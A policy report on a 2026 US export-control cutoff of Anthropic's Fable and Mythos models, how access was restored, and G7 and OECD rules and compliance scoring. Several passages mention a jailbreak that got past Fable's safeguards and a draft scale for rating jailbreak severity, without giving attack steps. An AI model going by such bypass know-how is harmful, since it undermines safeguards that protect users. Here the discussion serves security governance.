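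*FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, accused many of these people of arguing the opposite nine weeks earlier. In April the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had published a paper urging companies to prepare urgently for Mythos. The accusation has some merit, because the signatories wanted the controls on Mythos lifted too. But the two positions are compatible if, as Stamos said, Amazon had not extracted Mythos's full abilities from Fable.

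This letter may have helped officials choose whom to readmit first, but there is little sign that it changed their view of the risk. The only evidence in its favour is that the first organisations to regain access included cyber defenders, whose loss of access it had stressed. If the letter had persuaded the government, Commerce would probably have lifted the ban within days, accepted that Fable was no more dangerous than its rivals, and explained its reasoning. Instead, it waited 12 days before granting any exemption and kept its assessment private. Fable also returned with stricter safeguards, although the signatories had complained that the original ones already blocked too much.

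### Questions from Congress and the lawsuit

On 18 June four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published by Liccardo's office. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the fault. They also asked whether Commerce planned similar letters to other developers, and whether it would make general rules through a public process.

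They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick restored access to Mythos for the first users. The timing suggests a connection, but if their questions had been decisive, Lutnick should have answered some of them in his letters. As reported, neither letter sets out criteria for restoring access or compares Anthropic's models with others. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau BIS, appeared before a House committee in July and defended the absence of an interagency review. In August, five senators were still asking about notice and appeal.

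Congress had leverage over BIS, which was seeking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reported. That gave the bureau a reason to avoid a long dispute, though the budget hearing took place two weeks after the controls ended.

The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, the American start-up that had built its product on Fable, fits the dates better. Legion sued on 23 June, Lutnick issued the first exemption three days later, and he lifted all the controls within a week. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company had signalled it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. That request could have forced Commerce to defend its reading of export law at an early hearing, so the department had a motive to settle first.

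If that motive had been decisive, one would expect a court deadline just before the change, or relief designed to end the case. The first exemption did nothing for Legion, which needed Fable for its developers in Canada. The second gave Legion everything it wanted, but applied to everyone else too. Daily talks had also been going on for 11 days when Legion filed its suit. The suit may have made officials hurry, but no published evidence shows that it had any greater effect.

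### The cost to American users

The order had cut off American companies and agencies along with foreigners. If that was the deciding reason for restoring access, Americans should have regained it first, and they did. Anthropic, quoted by Mayer Brown, described the first group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to keep America the leader in AI while protecting its security.

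The order of release also suggests that the government worried more about damage to American cyber defence than about lost business. Federal agencies and the operators of critical systems got Mythos first, while ordinary businesses and consumers, who mainly used Fable, had to wait four more days.

One explanation combines the domestic cost with the bilateral talks. The cost gave Commerce a reason to end the ban, and the talks produced terms on which it could do so without admitting that the order had been a mistake. This explanation accounts for who was served first and for the conditions in both letters. Allied influence may also have played a part, but the explanation does not depend on it.

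### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Lutnick was letting the first users back onto Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and offered it only to a small group of partners that the US government had approved. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House had asked for the limit because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". It made the model generally available on 9 July.

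Officials also asked OpenAI to limit a model, which suggests that their concern in June went beyond the faulty safeguard that Anthropic repaired. The wider concern was who should receive powerful models and when, and that question was still open after the Anthropic dispute ended.

The second case went better in some respects. The government acted before the release, so nobody lost a service they already used, and the public waited less than two weeks. A short review like this could prevent another sudden shutdown. But OpenAI agreed to the request while its main rival was under an export order, so its consent was not entirely free. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal", and the company said that government approval of access should not become the long-term default.

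The US government approved the first partners for OpenAI's preview, and no account of the preview mentions allied governments having a say in the choice. Nine days earlier, Macron had urged Washington not to keep such AI to itself. This was the next major model after the Evian summit, so the allies' apparent absence from the process suggests that the summit had not changed American policy on access.

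### What the settlement left open

The immediate dispute ended on 30 June. Fable's users got their service back the next day, and Anthropic's foreign employees could work on both models again. Foreign Mythos users still had to wait, and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not receive Mythos 5 until September.

The two sides agreed on only part of a procedure for handling the next dispute. Anthropic promised to share models and information earlier. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. Officials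 might disagree, but they would have to specify which criterion they thought was scored wrongly.

Nobody in the government promised to use the scale, give notice or hear appeals. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the rules as ad hoc and reported an August deadline for standard tests of new models' security risks. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish its technical limits as a formal control once it had settled on them, so that every developer would know what level of capability concerned the government. The allies had even less guidance, and in the autumn Washington restricted and then restored early testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

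The government did not withdraw its legal claim. Lutnick attributed the lifting of the controls to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which is a change in the facts rather than in his reading of the law. He wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports and deemed exports of the models, which implies that he had been entitled to require one. The policy scholar Andrew Reddie had similarly argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the letter of 26 June did little to settle whether export controls suit a service whose underlying model never leaves the country.

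Legion dropped its suit, so no judge ruled on the question. BIS removed model weights from its control list in November, but that does not settle the question either, because the regulation Lutnick cited in June lets the bureau demand a licence for any item subject to the export rules, even one that is not on the list.

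## How G7 texts on AI become standards for developers

After the settlement of 30 June, the Commerce Department could still cut off a model's foreign users without notice. The allies could ask for a G7 text limiting that power, but it would not be legally binding, so its effect would depend on how governments and companies used it. The Hiroshima AI Process is the best available guide to what a G7 text on AI can achieve. Through it, the members have asked developers since 2023 to adopt particular safety practices, and some of the largest developers now report publicly on their practices.

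### From the Hiroshima code to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023. That October they issued guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI, and a voluntary code of conduct that covers the same points in more detail. The code lists 11 actions for developers, including looking for risks before and after release, protecting their systems against theft, publishing what their models can and cannot do, and sharing information about incidents.

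At first, outsiders had no organised way to find out who was following the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, to develop a way to monitor use of the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) traces the request to a declaration at Trento that March. The OECD tried out a questionnaire and launched it on 7 February 2025 as the Reporting Framework.

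Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that promised to take part. Seven were Japanese, including NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank, and six were American, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. None came from the other five G7 members. Japan had started the Hiroshima process, which may explain why so many of its companies joined early.

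The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD analysed them in September 2025. Its press release, carried in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), mentions advisory, research and educational institutions alongside technology and telecommunications companies, so the reports did not all come from companies that build frontier models.

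In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 alongside the digital ministers' meeting in Paris, with a questionnaire simplified to help small and medium-sized companies take part. The simpler form may attract more companies but yield less detail about the few that build the most powerful models.

The OECD (2026) also invited organisations to update their reports every year and set 1 September as the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis. Yearly updates would show whether a company had changed its practices, although the new questions will make comparison with the 2025 answers harder.

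### One action in practice

Under the second of the code's 11 actions, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after releasing a model, and deal with what they find. The jailbreak that Amazon reported in Fable was a problem of this kind.

The OECD's questionnaire covers the code's actions through questions about a company's policies and practices in areas such as risk assessment, risk management and incident reporting. To report on the second action, a developer would describe how it finds and addresses weaknesses after release. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable and its 30-day retention of customers' data are examples, although Anthropic described them in a public statement in June, not in an answer to the OECD. The OECD publishes companies' reports on its website, where customers, journalists and rival companies can read them.

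A reader can check whether an answer of this sort is complete and consistent with the company's other public statements. If a developer reports that it keeps data for 30 days, its customer terms should give the same figure. But the reader cannot tell whether the monitoring would catch a skilled attacker. Finding that out requires attacking the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Fable before its release. Such testing needs specialist staff and access to the model, whereas the framework collects developers' own descriptions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a voluntary structure for disclosing how an organisation manages risk.

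Even a full and honest answer would not have settled the dispute over Fable, because the code's second action does not specify how serious a weakness must be before a developer should withdraw a model, or how quickly the developer has to repair it. Both the officials who wanted Fable offline and Anthropic, which relied on monitoring, could have claimed that the code supported them.

Compliance with some G7 texts is easier to check because they are more technical. In mid-May 2026 the G7's national cybersecurity authorities published the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of the components in an AI system. Germany and Italy led the negotiation, according to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). A hospital buying an AI system can ask for the inventory and check that it includes each required item, which is much easier than judging whether the supplier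 manages risk well.

### The ministers' declaration of 29 May

When the digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, two weeks before the order against Anthropic, they made secure AI the first of their four priorities. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and security vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted governments to understand advanced AI better, and they praised the revised Reporting Framework as a way to bring different approaches to risk closer together.

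The ministers also promised to start discussions during the French presidency on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. They planned to involve the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing bodies cooperate.

Comparable assessments could have helped in June. Two institutes may test the same model with different attacks and count success differently, so one may find it dangerous and the other not, without either making a mistake. If they used comparable methods, an allied government could tell whether an alarming American result came from the model or from the test. But the ministers promised only discussions. They did not commit to accepting one another's results or to sharing a result before acting on it.

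The ministers also endorsed a common vocabulary for describing how open an AI model is, which they hoped would help give people access to a wider range of models. An ally that holds an open model's weights can keep running it during a cutoff, though this would not have helped users of Fable or Mythos.

Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reported that reservations from the United States had made the declaration less ambitious on the sustainability of data centres. The wording fits that report, since the ministers "commend" the new Reporting Framework but only "note" the French presidency's work on resource efficiency. The published passage on energy also contains two stray square brackets. Diplomats use such brackets to mark wording they have not yet agreed, so these may be left over from the negotiation. A rule limiting American export controls would have to get through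 the same kind of negotiation, and the United States would have much more at stake.

### What the leaders requested on 17 June

G7 leaders dealt with frontier models in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to further discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including for the financial sector, productivity and jobs. The ministers were to work with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies.

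The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group, which advises finance ministries and central banks, to improve information sharing and identify best practices in view of recent developments in frontier models. They encouraged more dialogue among national cybersecurity agencies, such as France's ANSSI, which meet in the separate Cybersecurity Working Group.

Both bodies could usefully examine what happens to a bank when a foreign government shuts off its AI supplier, but the leaders did not specifically ask them to. The leaders added "as appropriate" to their request to the cyber expert group, set no deadline for either body and did not ask for a public report. They were more exact on other subjects. In the G7's *Leaders’ declaration on the fight against drug trafficking* (2026), they told ministers to set up a network of ports and write an action plan against criminal infiltration, both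 by November 2026.

In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) announced a platform through which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about the models' effects on security. Ministers were to meet in September to finalise it, and several leaders would also meet. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group planned its second meeting for the autumn, before the United States took over the group's presidency for 2027.

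The finance ministers and the cyber expert group could carry out the leaders' instructions by holding further meetings and listing good practices for banks. Proposing a rule on when a government may withdraw a model would go beyond those instructions.

### Two phrases that are easy to misread

The Evian leaders' call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions" appears to be about trade in commodities, not a promise against another cutoff of access to AI models. It comes in the growth statement, between a sentence about stable markets for energy and other commodities and one about the importance of energy trade. The leaders were writing while conflict was disrupting shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and they were worried about supplies of oil, gas and fertiliser.

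An ally could reply that the call covers AI because it names no product. That reading is possible if the sentence is taken alone, but strained in context. Washington would also deny that its order was arbitrary, since it said it had acted on a security evaluation.

The G7 (2026) leaders used a similar phrase in a declaration on critical minerals, where they objected to arbitrary export restrictions on minerals and related items with military as well as civilian uses. They also promised to ensure that attempts to "weaponize economic dependencies fail", which sounds much like what European critics said about the Anthropic order. But the leaders were more concerned with keeping technology from rivals than with sharing it. In the same declaration they committed to coordinating "policy measures for technology control", and in the growth statement they supported action against technology leakage.

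An ally's best argument probably rests on the word "coordinate", because a government that cuts off its partners without telling them is not coordinating with them. But the sentence is mainly about industries that process and use critical minerals, so the United States could fairly say it never agreed to consult anyone about AI models.

The other phrase, "impartial evaluations and common standards", comes from the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, where they supported such evaluations "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter's July commentary leaves out that purpose and quotes the phrase as something the leaders agreed for assessing AI models, alongside their request to the cyber expert group. Researchers could use the passage to seek data on how a chatbot affects teenagers, but it does not establish a common test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

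According to Macron's account of their discussion, the leaders agreed to seek common standards for frontier models. He said this was "exactly what we have agreed upon", but the agreement does not appear in any of the nine texts the leaders adopted.

### The missing rule

Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*, counts 182 commitments in those nine texts. None of them limits a member's power to cut off foreign users of an AI model or requires it to warn anyone first.

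Only three of the nine texts mention AI: the growth statement, the call on minors, and the G7's *Leaders' call on the fight against cancer* (2026), which discusses AI as a tool for research and care. The other six are the declarations on minerals and on drugs, the G7 (2026) statement on geopolitical issues, the G7's *Leaders’ declaration on tackling migrant smuggling* (2026), the G7's *Leaders' declaration on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (2026), and the G7's *Leaders' call for a coordinated response to the Bundibugyo ebola outbreak* (2026).

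The Hiroshima code sets out what developers should do, so it does not cover cutoffs ordered by governments. In June the developer wanted to keep serving its customers, but a government stopped it. A rule on cutoffs would have to apply to the governments that wrote it.

### What a rule could contain

Anthropic, members of the House and five senators have already asked the US government for parts of such a rule, including a fair process, notice and appeal. The G7 could turn these requests into promises between its members.

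A promise of notice would be the simplest of these to write and the easiest to evade, because any government can declare an emergency. Members could address part of that problem by promising 14 days' notice in ordinary cases and agreeing that an emergency order lapses after seven days unless the government renews it with reasons. Under those terms, the United States could still have acted on 12 June, but Lutnick's letter, which had no end date, would have lapsed on 19 June, a week before the first users got Mythos back, unless the United States had justified renewing it to its partners.

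The reasons should at least identify the model, the kind of harm and what the developer has to do before access can return. Governments will not want to publish a working jailbreak, and they may have learned of a threat from secret sources, so they could give the details in confidence to allied security agencies and a short summary to the public. Macron proposed at Evian that the members' security agencies cooperate first, which would provide a channel for this. In June even a summary would have helped a hospital decide whether to check work it had already done with Fable.

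Continuity for essential services would be harder to arrange. The members would have to decide in advance which hospitals, banks and power companies qualify, and the developer would need a reliable way to recognise their accounts. The letter of 26 June showed that Commerce was willing to exempt named organisations once it had a list. It could have exempted them on the first day if the list had been ready.

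A developer could also promise such customers an older model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the ban, and a hospital that used Fable to summarise records could probably have managed with it. A power company using Mythos to search its control software for flaws would have lost more. Officials may have good reason to refuse any exemption if they suspect that the dangerous users are using the accounts of essential services, so the rule would have to let them exclude a particular organisation.

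The United States is very unlikely to let a foreign panel overturn a national security order, but it might accept a duty to reconsider its own order at fixed intervals and to answer an ally that requests an exemption for its users. Under such a rule, the British government could have applied in June on behalf of a hospital in Leeds, which had no way of applying to the Commerce Department itself. The G7 members' testing bodies could add an advisory opinion, which Washington could reject if it explained why.

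That opinion would need tests the members had agreed on beforehand. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the leaders accept the AI executives' offer of common standards, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and that they are enforceable. Wider participation would reduce the risk that companies write tests that suit themselves.

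It is less clear how enforceable test results would affect access. A government could forbid a developer to sell a model that had failed, but the allies worry about losing access to one that has passed. To protect them, the United States would have to promise not to restrict models that pass. It could hardly make that promise when it might later receive intelligence about a threat the test had missed. A duty to explain any departure from a shared result would be a smaller commitment, and the allies would still learn more than they did in June.

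The rule would apply equally to Britain, France and the other members if they ever restricted a model of their own, but the United States would give up far more freedom because most of the leading developers are American. In return, it could offer foreign customers some assurance that they would not suddenly lose access to American AI. Macron had argued that offering this assurance was in the United States' commercial interest.

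### How a rule could take hold

A G7 promise would be most secure if the United States wrote it into its own regulations. The Commerce Department could require that a private letter restricting an online service expire after a set time or include reasons. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected public, industry-wide rules, so the department may have a chance to add such terms. The Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering offer some precedent. They took hold because governments wrote them into national law and assessed one another's compliance. But those governments shared an interest in stopping criminals, whereas a rule on AI access would restrain a power that one member wants to keep.

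Governments could also set standards through their contracts with AI suppliers. In their May declaration, the G7 digital ministers observed that private buyers could draw on official guidelines for buying AI. Such guidelines could include terms requiring a warning as soon as the supplier hears of a possible restriction, a named fallback model and help with moving to another provider. A hospital with these terms would be better prepared for a cutoff but could not prevent one, because no contract can oblige an American company to disobey an American order. Legion LegalTech claimed a contractual right to use Fable but still lost access.

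Developers can do some of this work without waiting for governments. Unlike Anthropic in June, a company that has already verified which organisations use its models, and where they are, could comply with a narrower order without disconnecting everyone. The OECD could encourage this by adding a question on continuity of service to its questionnaire. Customers could then see from the answers which developers had prepared. A new question would also be far easier to agree on than a limit on export controls.

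### Do voluntary texts change anything?

One view is that voluntary texts can lead to law, because governments that have agreed on common terms can later write them into binding rules. The Hiroshima documents have moved partly in that direction. Japan's government included the principles in its 2024 guidelines for business, and the OECD turned a general code into a list of questions that companies answer in public. Both steps made the request to developers more detailed, but neither made compliance compulsory.

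Voluntary arrangements can also gain force when a government has another way to apply pressure. The US scheme for early access to frontier models gained force this way after Kessler pointed to his bureau's export powers. The G7 itself has no such powers, so only a member can give G7 texts this kind of force.

Sceptics think the companies are merely recording what they already do, and much of the evidence is consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their own safety frameworks before the questionnaire existed. Companies with good practices also have more reason than others to volunteer a report. The OECD's press release on the first round describes developers' increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating their models, but an improvement among companies that report does not show that reporting caused it. Showing that would require an example of a company changing a practice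 because it had to answer a question about it, or because a customer had read the answer.

The two views may be right about different companies. A large laboratory probably learns little from the questionnaire, while a small developer may find measures in it that it had not considered. The OECD had small developers in mind when it revised the framework. In *From commitments to coordination* (2026), published in G7 France: The Évian Summit, Federica Marconi of the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, saw the remaining difficulty as turning shared commitments into "robust operational frameworks".

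A rule on access would be harder to put into practice at first than the Hiroshima code was. Some leading developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities when the G7 leaders wrote the code, so they had to change little to follow it. In June the US government gave its allies no notice or reasons, and it has since defended how it acted. A G7 text would protect foreign users only if the US government changed its behaviour from the start.

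## How often G7 members keep their commitments on AI

A G7 promise to warn allies before cutting off a model would be of little use if the United States ignored it. On the eve of the leaders' lunch with AI executives at Evian, Kirton called the G7 a proven performer on AI. He put members' average compliance with their AI and quantum computing commitments at 74 per cent, and US compliance at 76 per cent. For the digital commitments made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the average was 91 per cent and the US figure was 84 per cent.

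The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, produces these scores and has reported on compliance every year since 1996. A score of 74 per cent does not mean that members kept 74 out of 100 commitments.

### How the Group scores a commitment

Analysts first search the summit's texts for commitments, using the rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A passage counts if it promises a distinct action or goal, is precise enough to measure, binds the members politically, concerns the future, and applies to the members themselves or to a body they control. "Pledge" and "will" normally qualify, while "welcome" and "recognize the importance" do not. "Support" and "encourage" depend on context.

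A sentence with two aims joined by "and" usually counts as two commitments, so the totals depend on how the texts are worded and on the coder's judgement. Kirton counted 182 commitments in the nine texts from Evian in June 2026, but only 172 in a fuller assessment of the same texts that he published in July.

The G7 Research Group then chooses about 20 commitments to follow. Between 1975 and 2015 it assessed 477 of 4,634, according to its own table. Analysts try to reflect the summit's main themes and documents, but they may also consider whether reliable information is available and whether members can carry out the commitment within a year. These last two criteria probably favour commitments with quick, visible results.

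For each chosen commitment, analysts look for public evidence of what the seven countries and the European Union did before the next summit. Each receives one of three scores:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance;
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress;
- −1 for failing to act, acting against the promise, or leaving no evidence that analysts can find.

To turn an average into a percentage, the Group adds 1, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100. An average of 0 becomes 50 per cent, so a commitment that all eight members have started work on but none has fulfilled scores 50 per cent.

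### The scores for AI and digital promises

The 91 per cent figure is based on six of the 20 commitments assessed in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which covers the period from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. The Group published the report on 10 June, two days before the order against Anthropic.

| Kananaskis commitment | Average | United States |
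|---|---|---|
| Work with developing countries to close digital divides | 94% | Full |
| Sustain investment in AI adoption by small and medium-sized companies | 88% | Partial |
| Promote investment in quantum research and commercialisation | 100% | Full |
| Promote security measures that resist quantum computers | 88% | Full |
| Support training for jobs in the quantum sector | 88% | Partial |
| Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | Full |

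The United States scored 83 per cent on the six digital commitments, with four full scores and two partial ones. Kirton's figure of 84 probably comes from rounding the average before converting it to a percentage. Only Japan did worse on these six, with 75 per cent, while Canada and the EU scored 100. Across all 20 commitments, the average was 80 per cent and the United States scored 73. Only two of the six digital commitments concern AI itself, and both are about increasing its use.

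The 74 per cent figure is harder to trace. Six months earlier, *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) had put average compliance on AI at 92 per cent, based on four assessed commitments, one each from the 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 summits. Adding the six from Kananaskis would leave the average at about 91 per cent. The 74 per cent figure must therefore cover a wider or different set of commitments, which Kirton does not list. Three of the original four commitments did not require a government to limit its own power over AI. The 2018 commitment was about retraining workers, the 2019 one about sharing research, and the 2021 one about winning partners over to the G7's approach to AI.

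### How many commitments the G7 has made

In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counts 33 technology commitments by G7 leaders in 2024 and 70 in 2025. AI accounted for over 85 per cent of the 2024 commitments and about two-thirds of those in 2025. Kirton counts only 25 AI commitments in 2024, which would be about three-quarters of Scott's total for that year.

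The number of commitments the G7 makes on AI depends largely on the host's interests. Canada's 2018 and 2025 summits produced most of the G7's AI and quantum commitments. Leaders made 24 commitments on AI in 2018, then only two over the next four years. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 commitments in 2018 dealt with the risks of AI, but only about 17 per cent of the AI commitments in 2025 did. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*, found that nearly half of all commitments made at the 2025 Kananaskis summit were digital, and that these prioritized AI adoption.

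Bitter notes that the digital share of commitments fell at Evian. The Group has not published a digital total for 2026. Kirton counts ten commitments on the online safety of minors and says there were few on AI or quantum computing.

No compliance report on the Evian summit had appeared by December 2026. The G7 Research Group's interim reports cover the months up to the change of presidency on 1 January. Its *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit* came out in March 2026, so the first Evian scores are likely in early 2027. The final scores should follow shortly before the United States hosts the next summit.

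### An example: the request to the cyber expert group

The Group has not scored the Evian leaders' request that the G7 cyber expert group enhance information sharing on frontier models "as appropriate", but an analyst could do so using the Group's rules.

The request would probably count as a commitment because the members control the expert group. The accompanying request to identify best practices could count as a second commitment.

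If France's central bank started sending the group regular reports on attacks made with frontier models, through a new secure channel, France would score +1. Germany would score 0 if its officials attended a meeting on the subject and its minister endorsed the request, but it shared nothing new. Italy would score −1 if analysts found no sign that it had done anything. If four members scored +1, three scored 0 and one scored −1, the average would be +0.375, or 69 per cent.

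That percentage would not measure how much information the members shared or whether the sharing prevented an attack. Governments tend to exchange such information in confidence, while the Group's analysts use public sources, so a government that shared a great deal could score below one that shared little and issued a press release. The words "as appropriate" would also let a member say that it had nothing appropriate to share, and the analyst would have to decide whether to believe it.

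The commitment covers information, so the United States could earn full marks for warning the group about AI attacks on banks even if, in the same week, it cut those banks off from the best model for defending themselves.

### Are weak promises easier to keep?

In two comparisons, members kept demanding commitments more often than weak ones, although vague promises might be expected to be easier to keep and so let a cautious summit score well. Kirton added the first comparison to the Global Governance Program's manual in March 2026. He sorted commitments by their verbs, treating "adopt" and "implement" as ambitious and "continue" and "reaffirm" as weak. Among the commitments assessed from the 1996 Lyon summit, compliance averaged 78 per cent for the ambitious ones and 60 per cent for the weak ones. Kokotsis, the Group's director of research, found a smaller gap for energy, with 86 per cent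 compliance for strongly binding commitments and 81 per cent for weakly binding ones.

For Kananaskis, the manual gives interim scores of 78 per cent for ambitious promises and 35 per cent for weak ones. The second figure is misleading because Kirton halved the weak promises' scores as a penalty for their lack of ambition. Without the penalty, the weak promises averaged about 70 per cent, and the overall average matches the published interim figure of 75 per cent. The penalty lowers the overall average to 61 per cent.

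This adjustment is the Group's main answer to the criticism that it rewards easy promises, and the unadjusted scores suggest that members do not keep weakly worded promises more often than others. But the verb indicates how firmly a government has committed itself, not how much it has to do. "Promote" counts as an ambitious verb, and all eight members earned full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology, a promise with no minimum sum that any government funding the field could meet. Dobson, a research associate of the Group, found that high compliance on development consistently came from low-cost actions directly within the leaders' control.

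At Kananaskis, G7 leaders also promised a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with criteria for minimum standards. An analyst could check whether the roadmap existed and what it contained. No member earned full marks, and the promise scored 31 per cent, the lowest of the 20 commitments.

An allied government should therefore consider how hard a promise would be to keep, not just how firmly it is worded. "We will give partners 14 days' notice" is as firm as "We will share best practices on AI", but it is harder to keep because it could force Washington to leave a model available that it believed was dangerous.

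### Would the members have acted anyway?

A government may score well just because it promised at the summit what it already planned to do. This would also explain why firmly worded promises score higher, since leaders are more willing to use strong language about plans their ministries have already approved.

The Group's rules only partly solve this problem. Normally only action taken after the summit counts. But a member that had already done everything the promise required can get full marks for not reversing those actions, and money announced in a budget shortly before the summit can count if the government spends it during the following year. The Global Governance Program also accepts that a member may fulfil a promise by chance, because its scores do not require strict proof that the summit caused the action.

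The Group warns in its manual against assuming that a G7 commitment fully caused a member's behaviour unless someone has traced in detail how the government reached its decision. The same promise may also appear in a national budget speech or another organisation's agreement. To show that the AI commitments affected what members did, one would need internal papers showing that a ministry changed its plans because of the summit, or a comparison with similar policies that the leaders had left out of their texts.

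The Group has a case for taking the scores seriously. Leaders and their officials spend a great deal of time negotiating these texts and would have little reason to risk their reputations on promises they did not mean to keep. Some scores may be too low because analysts miss actions that governments do not publish. According to the manual, summits can also produce private understandings that never appear in a communiqué. If Trump gave Macron an assurance at Evian about access, for example, the compliance scores would not reflect it.

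No independent study appears to have rescored compliance with the AI commitments. The scoring method goes back to the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, who studied the economic commitments made at summits from 1975 to 1989.

The manual offers one outside comparison, from political scientists at Laval University in Quebec. They found that the Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled an average of 33 per cent of their campaign pledges after one year and 72 per cent by the end of their terms. The 80 per cent for Kananaskis after one year is higher than both figures, but parties make campaign pledges for a term of about four years, as the manual points out, and G7 members get half marks for work in progress.

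### What the scores say about export controls

None of the six digital commitments made at Kananaskis required a government to refrain from anything. The most relevant to the Anthropic dispute was the commitment to help developing countries close digital divides, since the June order also cut off users in India and Kenya. An analyst could count the order against the United States, but would weigh 18 days without access to two models against a year of American programmes.

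The G7's record on trade is a closer guide to how members would treat a promise about export controls, because these controls restrict trade. Compliance on trade has averaged 70 per cent, compared with 78 per cent on all subjects, according to G7 France: The Évian Summit. Between 2020 and 2024, it was 96 per cent. The only trade commitment from Kananaskis that the Group followed was the one on minerals markets, which no member fully kept. These figures cover many kinds of trade policy, so they give only a rough idea of how members would act on export controls.

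The American scores on security are more worrying for the allies. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave the United States −1 on three of the 20 Kananaskis commitments: supporting peace in the Middle East, exploring ways to increase pressure on Russia, and helping countries in debt. The average score on the Middle East commitment was 94 per cent at the end of December 2025, which is too high for any member to have had a −1. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and by June its score on that commitment had fallen to −1, very probably because of the attack.

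The high score in December therefore did not show that the United States would keep the promise once it wanted to use force. A commitment to give notice before cutting off an AI model could have the same problem. In a year without a cutoff, the United States might well receive full marks. The promise would be tested only when an administration believed it could not wait, as officials said they believed on 12 June.

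## How earlier disputes over tax and export controls were settled

The United States has changed or traded away rules that affected other countries in several earlier disputes, even if a G7 promise would not restrain it in an emergency. The G7 settled one of these disputes, over a minimum tax on multinational companies, a year before the order against Anthropic. Governments dealt with disputes over encryption, hacking tools and chipmaking machines outside the G7.

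### The minimum tax and section 899

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed to a global minimum tax, which the OECD calls Pillar Two. Multinational groups with revenue above €750 million were to pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country where they operate, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains. If a group pays less than that in one country, the rules let another country collect the difference.

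Suppose an American group earned $100 million in a country that taxed it at 5 per cent, and owned the business there through a British holding company. Leaving aside allowances for staff and equipment, the group would owe another $10 million. The country where it earned the profit had the first claim, if it had a domestic top-up tax. The parent company's home country came next, but the United States had not adopted the rule that would let it collect, so Britain could collect the money as home of the holding company. Other countries where the group operated could collect anything still unpaid under a backstop rule.

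President Trump objected to foreign governments taxing American companies' income in this way. When he took office in January 2025, he declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, but other countries could still apply it to American groups. House Republicans then added a retaliatory tax, section 899, to the budget bill they passed in May. It would have raised American taxes on investors from countries whose taxes the US government considered unfair, including the minimum tax and digital services taxes. Foreign banks faced up to 20 per cent in additional tax, according to American Banker's *GOP drops 'revenge tax' after Bessent announces agreement*. Axios' *Big tech tax counterpunch makes it in Senate Finance text* (2025) reported that the Senate's version capped the increase at 15 per cent and would not have started until the end of 2026.

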